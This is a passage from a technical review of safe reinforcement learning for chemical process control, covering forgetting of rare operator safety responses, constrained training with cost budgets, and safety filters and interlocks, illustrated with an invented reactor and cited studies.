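The difference between the two KL protections is easiest to see in a reactor that has only a normal state and an upset state, and a controller that only decides whether to cut the feed. In an upset the clone cuts it at odds of 9 to 1, as the operators do. It also cuts the feed needlessly in one normal minute out of 1,000. Suppose the network has two weights, A and B, and that

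odds of a cut in normal running = A

odds of a cut in an upset = A × B

A, the odds of a cut in a normal minute, starts at about 1/1,000, and B, the factor by which an upset multiplies those odds, starts at about 9,000. Each needless cut loses $600, so training on normal minutes lowers A, while B stays the same until an upset occurs. By the time needless cuts have fallen to one in 20,000 minutes, the odds of a cut in an upset have also fallen by a factor of 20. The controller then cuts the feed in only 31% of upsets, although nothing in the reward discouraged cuts during upsets.

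A visited-state penalty slows this down but doesn't measure changes in the upset response. Until an upset happens, the penalty depends only on normal minutes, and training settles where A has fallen by a factor of 1 + 600/β, where β is the penalty in dollars per nat. Replay can instead take half its examples from logged upsets, so that B rises as A falls and the odds in an upset stay at 9 to 1.

| Training on normal minutes | Needless cuts | Upsets with a feed cut |
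|---|---|---|
| None (the clone) | 1 in 1,000 minutes | 90% |
| No protection | 1 in 20,000 and falling | 31% and falling |
| Visited-state penalty, β = $100 | 1 in 7,000 | 56% |
| Visited-state penalty, β = $300 | 1 in 3,000 | 75% |
| Replay of upsets | 1 in 20,000 and falling | 90% |

A very high β would also keep the response at 90%, but it would keep nearly all the needless cuts too. A real network has far more weights and shares them less completely, so these percentages can't be used to estimate how much a real controller would forget.

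The choice of which states to store matters as much as the decision to use replay. If operators spend one minute of each upset deciding to cut the feed, those minutes make up only one in 13,140 rows of the year's log. Replay that samples the log evenly would almost never include them, so engineers need to store upsets separately and sample them often. The log contains no pump failures, so engineers would have to simulate those states and ask operators how they would respond.

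Replay preserves the errors in the stored examples along with the correct responses. If the examples use the clone's actions as targets and the clone cuts the feed in only 60% of upsets, replay will keep the rate at 60%. Using the operators' logged actions in the same states as targets avoids this problem. This means continuing to clone during reinforcement learning, which *Integrating Behavior Cloning and Reinforcement Learning for Improved Performance* (2019) found essential for maintaining performance.

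### The early drop from wrong value estimates

A policy can also get worse in its first few updates because the value estimates used to train it are wrong. PPO compares the reward that follows an action with the reward a critic predicted from that state. Cloning doesn't train a critic, so the critic's estimates may be little better than random when reinforcement learning starts.

A poor critic is particularly harmful to rare responses. Suppose the critic predicts a total reward of 100 from an upset in which even the best response, cutting the feed, earns 60. When the controller cuts the feed, the update scores the result as 40 worse than predicted and makes a feed cut less likely next time. Over many upsets the error would roughly cancel out, because it would lower the score of every other response by the same 40. But if a batch contains a single upset, only the feed cut loses probability.

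One remedy is to train only the critic at first. Wołczyk and colleagues did this for 500 million steps before they trained the NetHack policy. On the reactor, a month with the policy frozen would include about three upsets, too few for the critic to learn the value of upset states. Engineers would need a simulator that produces upsets more often.

Another remedy is to calibrate the critic's value estimates during offline training. Some offline methods deliberately give low values to actions outside the log, which can make the estimates too low overall. If the usual action is worth 100 but the critic estimates 60, a new action worth 80 looks like an improvement and the policy switches to it. Cal-QL prevents this by keeping its estimates at or above the value of the behaviour in the log.

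A third method, Warm-Start RL (WSRL), discards the log at the handoff. It first runs the unchanged policy to collect *warm-up data*, which reduces the mismatch between the data the critic learned from and the data it will see next. A week of warm-up on the reactor would have a 46% chance of containing no upsets. In that case, the critic would start with a good sample of normal running but no data from the states where mistakes matter most.

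### Whether to keep the logs

Unlike WSRL, Cal-QL takes half of each training batch from the old log. Li, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, tried to explain why each approach does better on some tasks. They proposed comparing the average reward of the starting policy with the average reward in the log. Training should stay close to the policy if its average is higher, and keep using the log if the log's average is higher. If the two are about equal, the choice should make little difference.

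The tests covered 21 combinations of task and dataset, including simulated walking robots, mazes and robot hands. With three ways of training the starting policy, one of them cloning, this made 63 settings. The rule was right in 45 settings and recommended the worse approach in three. In the other 15, it predicted a difference where there was none, or no difference where there was one. When training failed, errors on the old data had exploded and the value estimates had diverged.

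The results are less helpful for a good clone, which should perform about as well as the operators it copied. Only eight of the 63 settings had a policy and log of similar quality, and the rule was right in two of them. Keeping the log was better in four, and staying close to the policy in two.

Average reward is also a poor guide to rare responses. A clone could match the operators' profit but cut the feed in only 60% of upsets, when the operators did so in 90%. The log would then be the better source for upsets. Engineers could apply the rule separately to each safety behaviour in their inventory. PPO can't easily mix old data into its batches, but it can use replay as an added penalty, as in the NetHack test.

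Li and colleagues also split the best performance a policy reaches into three parts: the better of the two starting levels, the largest drop below it during training, and the rise from the lowest point to the highest. If the operators score 100 and the controller falls to 70 before reaching 120, the sum is 100 − 30 + 50. The drop does no harm to a simulated robot, but a plant would have to run at that lower level until the controller recovered. Plant owners should therefore limit the drop, even if a method with a larger drop would finish higher.

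Lin, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Learning Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control*, train their controller offline under the guidance of a conventional control law, then deploy it through a weighted blend of control actions. Blending can soften an early drop in performance, but it can also conceal forgetting. If the old controller would stop the feed and the new one would leave it unchanged, an equal blend halves the feed. The plant may get through the upset without the engineers realising that the new controller has lost the response, so they should log what each controller would have done by itself.

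### The closest cases in process control

*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) reports only a few hardware applications of even the simpler step, training a network to imitate a predictive controller. In *Integrating process design and control using reinforcement learning* (2021), a policy first learns to match a demonstration controller, such as a PID loop, in the states that controller reaches, then trains with REINFORCE, a simple on-policy method. Like Gnu-RL, the building controller, this policy had no human emergency responses to forget.

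#### An oil-sands separation vessel

*A Hierarchical Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Optimization of Bitumen Recovery Rate* (Shafi, Velswamy and colleagues, 2020) simulates a large tank that separates bitumen, a heavy crude oil, from sand and water. Bitumen froth floats to the top, sand sinks, and a watery layer forms between them. The controller has to keep the boundary below the froth at a set level by changing how fast liquid leaves the middle layer.

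When the controller learned without guidance, its early actions pushed the vessel into an unstable region from which it couldn't recover. Shafi and colleagues therefore used a reward that penalised any action more than 5% away from an existing proportional controller's choice for the first 1,500 of the 20,000 training runs. One controller learned to stay within these bounds in fewer than 500 runs, but another took much longer, so the team set the length of this phase for the slowest case. They then removed the penalty, and the controller learned from the rest of the reward alone. It eventually tracked the set level better than the proportional controller.

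The paper distinguishes this from cloning because the controller explores within the 5% band instead of copying exact actions. It also calls its algorithm, A3C, off-policy, though A3C is usually classed as on-policy because it learns from recent copies of the policy it is training.

The experiment is good evidence that guidance can get a controller safely through its first actions. It can't show whether rare responses survive, because the teacher was a proportional controller, which only corrects the level in proportion to the error and has no emergency response to teach. Each run covered 4,000 simulated hours, so the controller trained for the equivalent of more than 8,000 years after the guidance ended. If the teachers were human, the controller would have plenty of time to forget anything they taught that the reward didn't maintain.

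The vessel did have one clear safety margin. If the bottom layer gets too dense, sand can block the outlet pipe. Earlier work put the danger point at 1,650 kg/m³, but Shafi and colleagues set their limit at 1,480 kg/m³ and trained a separate controller to stay below it. They had written this margin into the task, so it didn't depend on the controller retaining behaviour learned from a demonstration.

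#### The algae reactor in Almería

The algae reactor provides evidence from real equipment, although its controller was trained off-policy. Gil and colleagues trained the controller on four days of data from a PI loop, then ran it for eight days in June 2025. Every ten seconds, the controller chose how much carbon dioxide to inject to control the pH.

The largest deviation in the four days under the PI loop was 0.27. Excluding a sensor recalibration and some communication failures, the largest under the new controller was 0.11, and in the last three days it was 0.08. The two controllers ran on different days, so weather and plant operation may explain part of the difference. In the earlier three-day simulation, where conditions were identical, nightly retraining reduced total pH error by 5% and valve movement by 6% compared with leaving the same controller unchanged. There was no early collapse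 in either test, perhaps partly because each night's training was short.

As new data replace the original four days in the algae controller's store of examples, any rare responses from those days would eventually disappear from it. In the robot test, Wołczyk and colleagues reserved a tenth of a similar store for old examples, which preserved much of what the policy had known. The algae controller could do the same.

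The reward is also relatively insensitive to large errors. It is the negative logarithm of the squared pH error plus a small constant, so doubling the error from 1 to 2 lowers the reward about as much as doubling it from 0.01 to 0.02. Gil and colleagues chose this because events such as sensor calibration cause large false errors that could destabilise training. On a reactor that can run away, this reward would give little weight to the large excursions that matter most.

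They report no test of the retrained controller on the original four days. They could check for forgetting with little compute by running each night's new version on the stored states from those days and comparing its actions with those of the version that first went live.

#### A dividing-wall column

Unlike those two controllers, Park and co-workers' distillation controller, which Bloor and colleagues list, learned from people. It runs a dividing-wall column, in which an internal partition lets one column do the work of two. Its first stage was offline reinforcement learning, so it had been trained to maximise a reward before it had any contact with the plant.

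To find out whether a safety behaviour survived, engineers would need to compare the actions of the operators, the offline policy and the tuned policy in the states where operators had stepped in. Without the operators' actions, they would miss any response that offline training had already removed. They would also need the offline policy's actions to tell which stage had removed a response, and whether replay during online tuning would have helped.

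## Writing safety as a constraint with a budget

Replay keeps a response that operators have demonstrated, but it doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. A penalty in the reward does, if someone can decide how much each violation should count against performance. The facility managers in Luo and colleagues' cooling project found this very hard. People may find it easier to say how much violation they would tolerate, and many training methods take that number as an input.

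### A limit instead of a price

A *constrained decision problem* keeps safety out of the reward and counts it separately, as a cost. (Cost here measures violations, not money.) The task is to

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

where R(π) is the total reward policy π earns on average, C(π) is its average total cost, and d is the *cost budget*, the amount of expected violation that the method permits.

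On the invented reactor, each minute above 192 °C could have a cost of 1, because a pump failure at that temperature would take the reactor past 200 °C. Suppose the trained controller holds the temperature to a standard deviation of 1 °C. At a mean of 190 °C, the highest the inventory allows, the temperature is above 192 °C for 2.3% of the time, or about 33 minutes a day. The engineers therefore set d at 33.

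The usual solution uses a *Lagrange multiplier*, λ, which is a price per unit of cost that the training program adjusts as it goes:

1. Run the current policy and measure its average cost, C.
2. Change λ to max(0, λ + α(C − d)), where α sets the size of the change.
3. Train the policy to maximise reward minus λ times cost.
4. Repeat.

Suppose α is 0.005 and λ starts at zero. With no price on time above the line, training raises the mean to 192 °C, and the reactor spends 720 minutes a day above the line. The update then raises λ to 0.005 × (720 − 33), or about $3.44 a minute. At that price the best mean is just under 190 °C, with 29 minutes above the line. This is slightly below the 33-minute budget, so λ falls and settles at about $3.09, where the controller uses the whole budget. Estimating the damage directly gave a similar price, $3.17, but this method doesn't need that estimate.

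The controller violated the limit badly before the penalty rose. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* that methods of this kind typically guarantee a safe policy only in the long run, possibly after an unlimited number of violations. For a real plant, the early rounds of training would have to run in a simulator.

### Why the controller spends its allowance

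At the solution, as Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025) note in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*,

λ(C − d) = 0

At the optimum, either the penalty on time above 192 °C is zero or that time is exactly at the limit. A controller this steady, running at 188 °C, would spend about one minute above 192 °C every three weeks. That is below the limit, so the penalty falls to zero and the controller raises the temperature to 190 °C, which earns an extra $20 an hour.

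That is harmless if the budget is right. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* illustrates a budget with an electric car that must reach a charging station before its battery runs out. The car loses nothing by arriving with the battery nearly empty. But safety budgets are often guesses. The operators controlled the reactor less steadily than the new controller does, and it spent 131 minutes a day above 192 °C. If the engineers had used that figure as the budget, the new controller could have run at 190.7 °C, leaving a margin of 9.3 °C when it needs 10 °C.

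A budget on the average also does little to limit the worst day. An average of 33 minutes a day above the limit could mean 33 minutes every day or one entire day in every 44. The budget treats 193 °C and 199 °C the same unless the engineers weight hotter minutes more heavily. Many methods also discount future violations. With a discount factor of 0.99 per minute, a violation eight hours away counts for less than 1% as much as one happening now.

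Castellano and colleagues give a small example of how much damage can vary between episodes when only its average is limited. An agent repeatedly chooses between going left, which earns one point and does one unit of damage, and going right, which ends the episode. If average damage per episode is limited to 5 units, the best policy that looks only at the current state goes left with probability 5/6 at each step. By the paper's formula, a third of episodes exceed 5 units under this policy, and about one in 38 reaches 20 or more. If no episode may exceed 5 units, the best policy goes left five times and then right.

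The second policy has to track accumulated damage, so a plant controller with a daily limit would need the minutes already used that day as an input. The policy also uses its whole allowance every time. A stricter limit removes the bad episodes but still doesn't reward the policy for staying below the limit.

### Averages, probabilities and limits at every step

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a constraint that requires the system to stay within a safe set for the whole run with probability at least 1 − δ. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a related constraint, which limits the chance that total cost exceeds a threshold. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes the strictest version, which requires that chance to be zero. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds limits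 that must hold at every step, which researchers have used for planetary exploration and healthcare.

The choice changes how the reactor runs. Suppose the engineers allow the temperature to pass 192 °C on only 1% of days. If each minute's reading is independent, the same steady controller must keep its mean temperature at 187.7 °C instead of 190 °C. A budget of 0.01 minutes a day would also guarantee the 1% limit, because the average number of minutes above 192 °C can't be less than the chance of having any. The 1% limit doesn't guarantee that budget, since the one bad day in 100 could contain 1,440 such minutes.

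The table applies each kind of limit to the six classes of safety behaviour in the inventory. Its entries follow from the definitions, not from tests on a plant.

| Safety behaviour | Limit on the average | Limit on the probability | Limit at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions never taken | Only with a budget of zero | Allows an occasional lapse | Yes |
| Margin | Yes, but cool days can pay for hot ones | Yes, over a day or a run | Yes for a setpoint, but not for a temperature that varies at random |
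| Small moves and waiting | Limits total movement, not its timing | Limits the chance of an oversized move | Yes, if the controller receives its recent moves |
| Rare responses | Only if counted per upset | Only if counted per upset | Yes, if a fixed rule says when to respond |
| Cross-checking | Limits feed increases per disagreement | Limits the chance of any such increase | Can forbid raising the feed while instruments disagree |
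| Help and override | Limits missed calls per case | Limits the chance of a missed call | Can require a call or forbid an opposing move |

A rare response, such as cutting the feed during an upset, needs its own budget. Suppose the engineers instead count each missed cut as one unit against the budget for hot minutes. Never cutting the feed would then add 40 units a year, or 0.11 a day, which is 0.3% of the allowance. The controller could offset that by running very slightly cooler. A separate budget might allow four missed cuts in every 40 upsets, and the engineers would need to simulate enough upsets to measure that rate.

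### Marvel and the policies that earned too little

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning*, studied how a policy's caution changes when training continues under a budget. They first trained policies offline with CPQ, which raises the estimated cost of actions outside the data, then fine-tuned them with the off-policy method SAC and a Lagrange multiplier. The main tests covered six simulated tasks with balls, cars and walking robots, with a limit of 20 units of cost per episode. The data came from a benchmark and a random policy, not from people.

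In BallCircle, where a ball earns reward for circling quickly within boundaries, the offline policy scored 166 at a cost of 11. After 100 updates of direct fine-tuning, its cost fell to zero and its reward to 55. Chen and colleagues call this "inertia" and treat it as a fault, because the policy was not using the cost that the limit allowed. The same pattern appeared in AntCircle. In the other four tasks, the directly fine-tuned policies were over the limit after 100 updates, with costs from 22 to 181.

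They trace the problem to two mismatches, the first of which is in the value estimates. Violations are rare in the data, so the cost critic predicts almost no cost for familiar actions, while CPQ trains it to predict high costs for unfamiliar ones. The policy therefore keeps to familiar actions, even if better ones are nearby. In BallCircle, the reward critic's ranking of logged actions had a correlation of −0.39 with their true ranking, so it tended to rank worse actions higher.

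The second mismatch is in the multiplier. Another offline method, BEAR-lag, ended with a multiplier of about 1,500 in BallCircle, but online training needed only about 0.65. Starting online training with the old value would stop the policy from exploring, while starting at zero lets the policy break the limit until the multiplier has risen enough to prevent it.

Their method, Marvel, corrects both. Before fine-tuning, it keeps the policy fixed and retrains the critics on the old data without the pessimism, adding a bonus for states where the policy is uncertain. This raised the correlation from −0.39 to 0.83. The new estimates are too optimistic about unfamiliar actions, but the team welcomes this because it encourages exploration.

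During fine-tuning, Marvel sets the multiplier with a PID rule that takes the policy's cost as its measurement and the limit as its setpoint. The rule responds more strongly while the cost is over the limit.

The table gives reward, then cost, averaged over five training runs. The last two rows start from BEAR-lag instead of CPQ.

| Task | Before fine-tuning | Direct, a fifth of the way | Direct, end | Marvel, end |
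|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallCircle | 166 / 11.0 | 55 / 0.0 | 177 / 18.5 | 604 / 19.8 |
| BallRun | 262 / 3.0 | 346 / 22.1 | 132 / 23.0 | 307 / 5.5 |
| CarCircle | 265 / 14.0 | 73 / 71.1 | 142 / 24.1 | 341 / 19.5 |
| CarRun | 544 / 72.0 | 384 / 64.4 | 391 / 16.9 | 548 / 18.2 |
| AntCircle | 4.0 / 39.0 | 1.1 / 0.0 | 1.3 / 0.0 | 5.6 / 0.9 |
| HalfCheetah | 113 / 17.0 | 1,696 / 180.5 | 974 / 15.4 | 1,545 / 20.0 |
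| BallCircle (BEAR-lag) | 394 / 19.0 | 175 / 101.9 | 440 / 100.0 | 552 / 15.2 |
| CarRun (BEAR-lag) | 270 / 17.0 | 399 / 38.1 | 205 / 50.1 | 511 / 19.2 |

Marvel finished with more reward than direct fine-tuning in all eight settings, and its final cost never exceeded the limit. But its cost could spike early in training, and in CarRun with the BEAR-lag start it was still at 60 a fifth of the way through.

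### Was the caution worth keeping?

In BallCircle, the policy was cautious before fine-tuning and became even more cautious for a while once fine-tuning began, with no special protection. It stayed cautious because its value estimates were wrong, so the result does not show that a safety behaviour survived further training. By the end of direct fine-tuning, its cost was back up to 18.5, with hardly more reward than at the start.

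In the two BallCircle rows, both starting policies were within the cost limit and were trained with the same online method. The cost of the policy from CPQ dropped to zero, while the cost of the one from BEAR-lag rose from 19 to 102 and stayed near 100. A safe starting policy was evidently not enough, and the difference suggests that much depended on the pessimistic estimates.

Marvel, on the other hand, is built to use the gap. Its final cost was within 2 units of the limit in five of the eight settings. In BallCircle the distance to the limit shrank from 9 units to 0.2. Chen and colleagues also tested versions with parts of the critic correction removed, and each improvement in reward used more of the allowance:

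| Critic correction in BallCircle | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cost critic only | 64 | 5.3 |
| Reward critic only | 365 | 11.2 |
| Both | 511 | 16.9 |
| Both, with the uncertainty bonus | 604 | 19.8 |

BallRun is only an apparent exception. Marvel finished there with a reward of 307 at a cost of only 5.5, but another method in the same test reached 339 at a cost of 19.9, so more reward was available at a higher cost and Marvel hadn't found it.

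If 20 is an acceptable cost, Chen and colleagues are right to call the gap waste. On a plant, however, the gap may be the operators' allowance for hazards that the budget leaves out, and Marvel would remove it. Engineers who use a method like this should set the limit at the cost they want the controller to run at, rather than the highest cost they could accept.

That usually means a tight limit, and multiplier methods have the most trouble with tight limits. Chemingui and colleagues report that these methods tend to oscillate or learn policies that earn almost no reward, and list industrial processes among the applications that need small budgets. Their own method chooses between a few fixed values of the multiplier instead of adjusting it continuously. Even with two values, it stayed within small budgets and earned high rewards on benchmark tasks.

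In another test in the Marvel paper, Chen and colleagues cloned the behaviour in the dataset, estimated the clone's values, and began fine-tuning with those estimates. The fine-tuned controller failed to keep the cost below the limit, even with the adaptive multiplier. They attribute this failure to unsafe actions that the clone had copied. Operators' logs should contain fewer unsafe actions than data partly generated at random, but the Texas City start-ups show that they can contain some.

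### Fine-tuning that starts with violations

Two robotics studies began with the opposite problem, too many violations. In *FOSP*, Cao, Xin and colleagues (2024) trained policies on camera images, using a learned model to predict the results of actions. To fine-tune a policy, they froze it and trained a new one beside it. At each step both policies propose an action, and the program picks one at random, favouring the action with the better balance of predicted reward and cost. This lets the old policy keep acting while the new one is still poor.

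Across five simulated navigation tasks, average cost fell from 7.6 to 0.5 during fine-tuning, and average reward rose from 11.1 to 16.2. In another experiment, a real robot arm had to reach a target without hitting obstacles it hadn't met in training. It broke a safety constraint in 50 to 60% of tests before fine-tuning, depending on the task, and in 20 to 30% afterwards. These rates are rough because each task had only 20 tests, and even the lower ones are too high for a plant to accept.

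Policies trained on mostly unsafe data became too cautious, while those trained on mostly safe data became too aggressive because the data contained too few violations for the model to learn to predict their cost. An operators' log is nearly all safe data, so engineers would probably need to add simulated accidents before using this method.

Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Aware RL*, come closer to the full sequence of cloning followed by on-policy learning. They cloned a policy from demonstrations of a task, improved it offline, then continued training it with PPO. They also trained a recovery policy and a predictive model offline and froze both. The recovery policy was cloned from demonstrations of escaping near-failures. The model predicts whether the task policy's next action will lead to a failure within a few steps. If the predicted risk is too high, the recovery policy acts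 instead.

Adding a recovery policy to the same training reduced the number of episodes with failures by an average of 43.6% over a million steps in each of four simulated tasks. On a real robot arm, failures fell by 73.1% over 50 training episodes per task. The simulated policies still failed in 879 to 3,393 episodes per task, which would be intolerable for a reactor.

This design suits rare responses because PPO never updates the recovery policy, so further training can't erase what it learned. On the invented reactor, engineers could clone the feed cut from the 40 upsets and freeze it as a separate policy. The design's weak point is the model that triggers the recovery policy. When Li and colleagues replaced that model with a simpler risk estimate, failures in a ball-kicking task rose by 92%. The model also needs examples of failure, which the team collected by deliberately steering the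 robot into trouble. For a runaway reaction, engineers could do this only in a simulator.

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned the same starting policy with three standard constrained methods, including PPO with a Lagrange multiplier. In a pushing task, the PPO version earned a reward of 421, compared with 4,594 for their own method. They suggest the constrained methods pull the policy away from the states it learned in. They report only reward for this comparison, so it doesn't show which policies were safer.

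### Why these results differ

Marvel reports too much caution in some tasks, while the other two papers report too little. What each policy learned about unfamiliar actions during offline training partly explains the difference. CPQ assigns these actions a high cost, which can keep a policy from changing. The comparison runs in *Failure-Aware RL* had no such penalty, and PPO explores by taking random actions, which led to failures.

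The budgets differed too. Marvel lets the policy incur up to 20 units of cost. FOSP aims for states from which it predicts no violations, so it has no allowance, and its cost fell as its reward rose. *Failure-Aware RL* applies its threshold to each action as the robot moves, so the task policy can't make up for a failure now by being cautious later.

Newer work treats offline caution as a starting point. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that conservatism came to dominate offline methods because researchers expected to deploy the policy unchanged. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) goes further than CPQ by both raising the predicted cost and lowering the predicted reward of unfamiliar actions. This pessimism is sensible for a controller that will never train again, but it could cause the inertia Chen and colleagues describe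 if training continues.

### Falling back on the clone

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) uses a cautious prior policy as a fallback while a new policy learns. Before each action, the method, SOOPER, adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the further cost if the controller takes that action and then hands over to the prior. If the total reaches the budget, the prior acts instead.

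Suppose the reactor has a daily budget of 33 minutes above 192 °C and has used 20 by 6 p.m. If the next move is estimated to add 14 more, the total would reach 34, so the fallback takes over. The new policy trains in a learned simulator, where a run ends whenever the fallback would take over. The final reward for that run is a low estimate of what the prior would earn from then on. The new policy therefore learns to avoid triggering the fallback when it can earn more by itself.

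Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SOOPER keeps the policy within its expected-cost budget in every training episode, not just at the end. It stayed within the limits in all five of their main simulated tasks. On a real remote-controlled race car, it roughly doubled the prior policy's reward without breaking the constraint.

The proof assumes that the prior is safe under every plausible model of the process. The clone of the reactor's operators wouldn't meet this budget, because it would spend about 131 minutes a day above 192 °C, as they did. Engineers would have to lower its mean temperature to 186 °C before using the method. The budget still limits only an average, and the method assumes separate episodes that each start fresh, which suits batch processes better than a plant that runs for months.

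*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) describes another combination, limiting both the expected cost and how far the policy may depart from the logged behaviour. For a cloned controller, the first limit would set a budget for the listed hazards, and the second would give some protection to unlisted habits, although it would have the weaknesses of the KL penalty.

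### Constraints nobody wrote

Wendl and colleagues argue that separating safety from the reward stops a policy from exploiting the reward at the expense of safety. This holds only for hazards that the cost function includes. For example, if the cost function does not penalise failing to call the supervisor, a controller can stay within every budget without ever calling.

The logs can't easily fill these gaps, because good operators leave few violations to learn from. *SaFormer*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), trains a policy that takes the cost limit as an input, so engineers can tighten it later without retraining. But the method needs logged runs with different costs. Zhang and colleagues concede that the method may be no different from imitation if every run is free of violations and the limit is zero.

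*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) learns the cost function from people's preferences instead. It starts with existing comparisons, then asks people to label small batches of the new policy's runs as training continues. The later labels are the useful ones for a plant, because they let operators object to controller behaviour they never thought to forbid. As with any comparison of runs, though, operators still have to remember to consider the pump in runs where it hasn't failed.

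## Limits, interlocks and operator override outside the learner

Budgets and penalties shape a controller only while it trains, and further training can undo what they achieved. Plants can also set limits in the ordinary control software or in separate hardware, where training can't change them. A setpoint limit of 190 °C on the invented reactor will still be 190 °C after a million more training updates. But a limit also affects what the controller learns to do within it.

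The table lists the main devices. Shields, control barrier functions and predictive filters are all *safety filters*, programs that check each action a controller proposes and replace unsafe ones.

| Device | What it guarantees | What it relies on | What it can't preserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clamp | A command stays within a fixed range | The sensor behind the controlled variable | Waiting, rare responses |
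| Rate limit | Moves stay below a fixed size in a fixed time | A record of recent moves | The judgement that a large move is needed |
| Shield | No forbidden action in any listed state | Correct sorting of plant conditions into a finite list | Anything not on the list |
| Control barrier function | The plant doesn't cross a boundary | A model of how actions change the plant, and valves strong enough to act | Margin inside the boundary |
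| Predictive safety filter | A route to a known safe state always exists | A model, a bound on its errors and time to compute | Responses to hazards the model omits |
| Fallback controller | Familiar control after a switch | A trigger that acts early enough | Responses the fallback never had |
| Safety instrumented system | A trip at a fixed limit, with a known chance of failure | Its own sensors, logic and valves, and regular tests | Margin below the limit, calls for help |

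### Clamps, rate limits and interlocks

A clamp replaces any command outside a fixed range with the nearest value inside it. ENEOS, for example, put rule-based limits around its distillation controller. If the invented reactor's controller chooses the temperature setpoint, a clamp at 190 °C preserves the 10 °C margin regardless of the reward. If the controller moves the valves directly, no clamp on a valve can preserve that margin, because the same coolant flow gives different temperatures with different feeds. In either case, if the thermometer reads 3 °C low, the reactor would be at 193 °C when the reading is 190 °C.

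Rate limits need a carefully chosen time window. The operators move the coolant valve by at most 2% in five minutes. A limit of 2% per minute would allow 10% in that time, so the limit has to apply to the total over any five minutes. It also has to leave room for an upset. One solution is to limit only the moves that add heat. The controller could then raise the feed or close the coolant valve only slowly, but could cut the feed or open the coolant valve as fast as the equipment allows. (Cooling too fast has its own danger, since unreacted material can build up and react later, so a real plant might need a looser limit on those moves as well.)

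A clamp can stop the controller from raising the feed when the temperature is above 194 °C, but it can't make the controller cut the feed in an upset. An *interlock* can cut the feed, because it forces or blocks an action whenever a stated condition holds. Engineers could program the reactor to close the feed valve whenever the temperature is on course to reach 200 °C within five minutes. If its sensors and valve worked, the interlock would cut the feed in all 40 of a year's upsets, compared with 36 for the operators. But it wouldn't respond to an odd noise from the pump.

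### Filters that look ahead

A temperature of 191 °C may be safe when falling but unsafe when rising fast. Filters account for this by using a *safe set*, the states from which some sequence of actions can avoid failure indefinitely. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines a perfect filter as one that allows any action that keeps the system in the largest possible safe set and replaces any other action with one that does.

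A control barrier function slows the approach to a boundary. If h is the distance to the boundary, the filter allows only actions that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −κh

where κ is a constant. With a boundary of 192 °C on the reactor and κ at 0.2 per minute, the temperature may rise by 0.4 °C a minute at 190 °C but only 0.1 °C a minute at 191.5 °C. The filter needs a model to work out which valve moves meet this condition, and it can't help if the coolant valve is already fully open.

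A predictive safety filter simulates the proposed action, then looks for a sequence of moves that ends in a known safe state. If there isn't one, it makes the smallest change to the action that makes such a sequence possible. *Risk-Triggered Search* (2026) points out that both kinds of filter depend on known or identified dynamics, which many plants don't have. It also warns that the smallest change can shrink a robot's move towards an obstacle until the robot stalls. On the reactor, the smallest safe change to "hold the feed" might be a 20% cut, whereas the operators would have stopped the feed.

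Oh and colleagues proved that the best policy trained and run with a perfect filter performs as well in the long run as the best policy that never fails. The proof assumes that training starts in the safe set and that the system doesn't change over time, though catalysts age and heat exchangers get dirty.

Their practical advice is to use the most permissive filter available. On a plant, this could remove the operators' margin, because the controller will run wherever the reward is highest within the filter's limits. If failure is defined only as exceeding 200 °C with the pump working, the safe set may well include 199 °C. The filter preserves the hazard margin only if it accounts for pump failure. Before each move, it could simulate the move followed by an immediate pump failure and a full feed cut. It would allow a move to 191 °C, because the temperature would peak at 199 °C after the failure,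 and refuse a move to 193 °C, because the peak would be 201 °C.

Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on a simulated car in two driving tasks. The first simulated each proposed action followed by a fallback policy, and had no violations in five training runs per task. The second used a learned estimate of safety and had some violations, though fewer than the two standard methods without a filter. Policies trained with either filter earned at least as much reward as those methods. The simulation-based filter could be strict because a stopped car is safe, whereas a reactor has no equally quick way to reach a safe state.

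Learned filters don't need an explicit model, but their guarantees are weaker. *FAITH* (2026) trains a task policy with PPO through a filter that learns separately, with no safety term in the task reward. The paper acknowledges that its theoretical result covers only a perfect filter, so the result doesn't guarantee that the deployed controller is safe. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns a predictive filter whose structure allows a formal safety check, but leaves uncertain dynamics and real equipment to future work.

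### How a controller comes to depend on its filter

Suppose the reactor's reward rises with temperature and a clamp caps the setpoint at 190 °C. Proposals of 191 °C, 195 °C and 230 °C all produce 190 °C and earn the same reward, so the data give the controller no reason to prefer the lowest. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this *action aliasing*. After long training the controller might propose 230 °C every time. The plant would look safe until somebody switched the clamp off or raised it to 195 °C for a trial.

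Engineers can treat the filter as part of the plant, in which case the critic has to learn its effect from experience, or as the last step of the policy. In the second arrangement, the training program calculates how the filtered action changes with the proposed action. Aliasing, where different proposals produce the same filtered action, can make that change zero, which leaves the policy with no signal to learn from. Markgraf and colleagues found that aliasing did more harm in this arrangement, though suitable corrections let it match or beat the first.

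For power systems, Tabas and Zhang (2022) map unsafe actions into the interior of the safe range instead of onto its edge. This can keep different proposed actions distinct.

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured how much a controller can come to depend on a filter. They used PPO to train a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight in a permitted space 5% smaller than the figure, so following the path exactly would break the limit. They trained some controllers with a predictive filter and a penalty proportional to the square of each correction. The table gives average scores out of 250, excluding the penalty.

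| Training | Score with the filter | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 200.2 | 222.1 |
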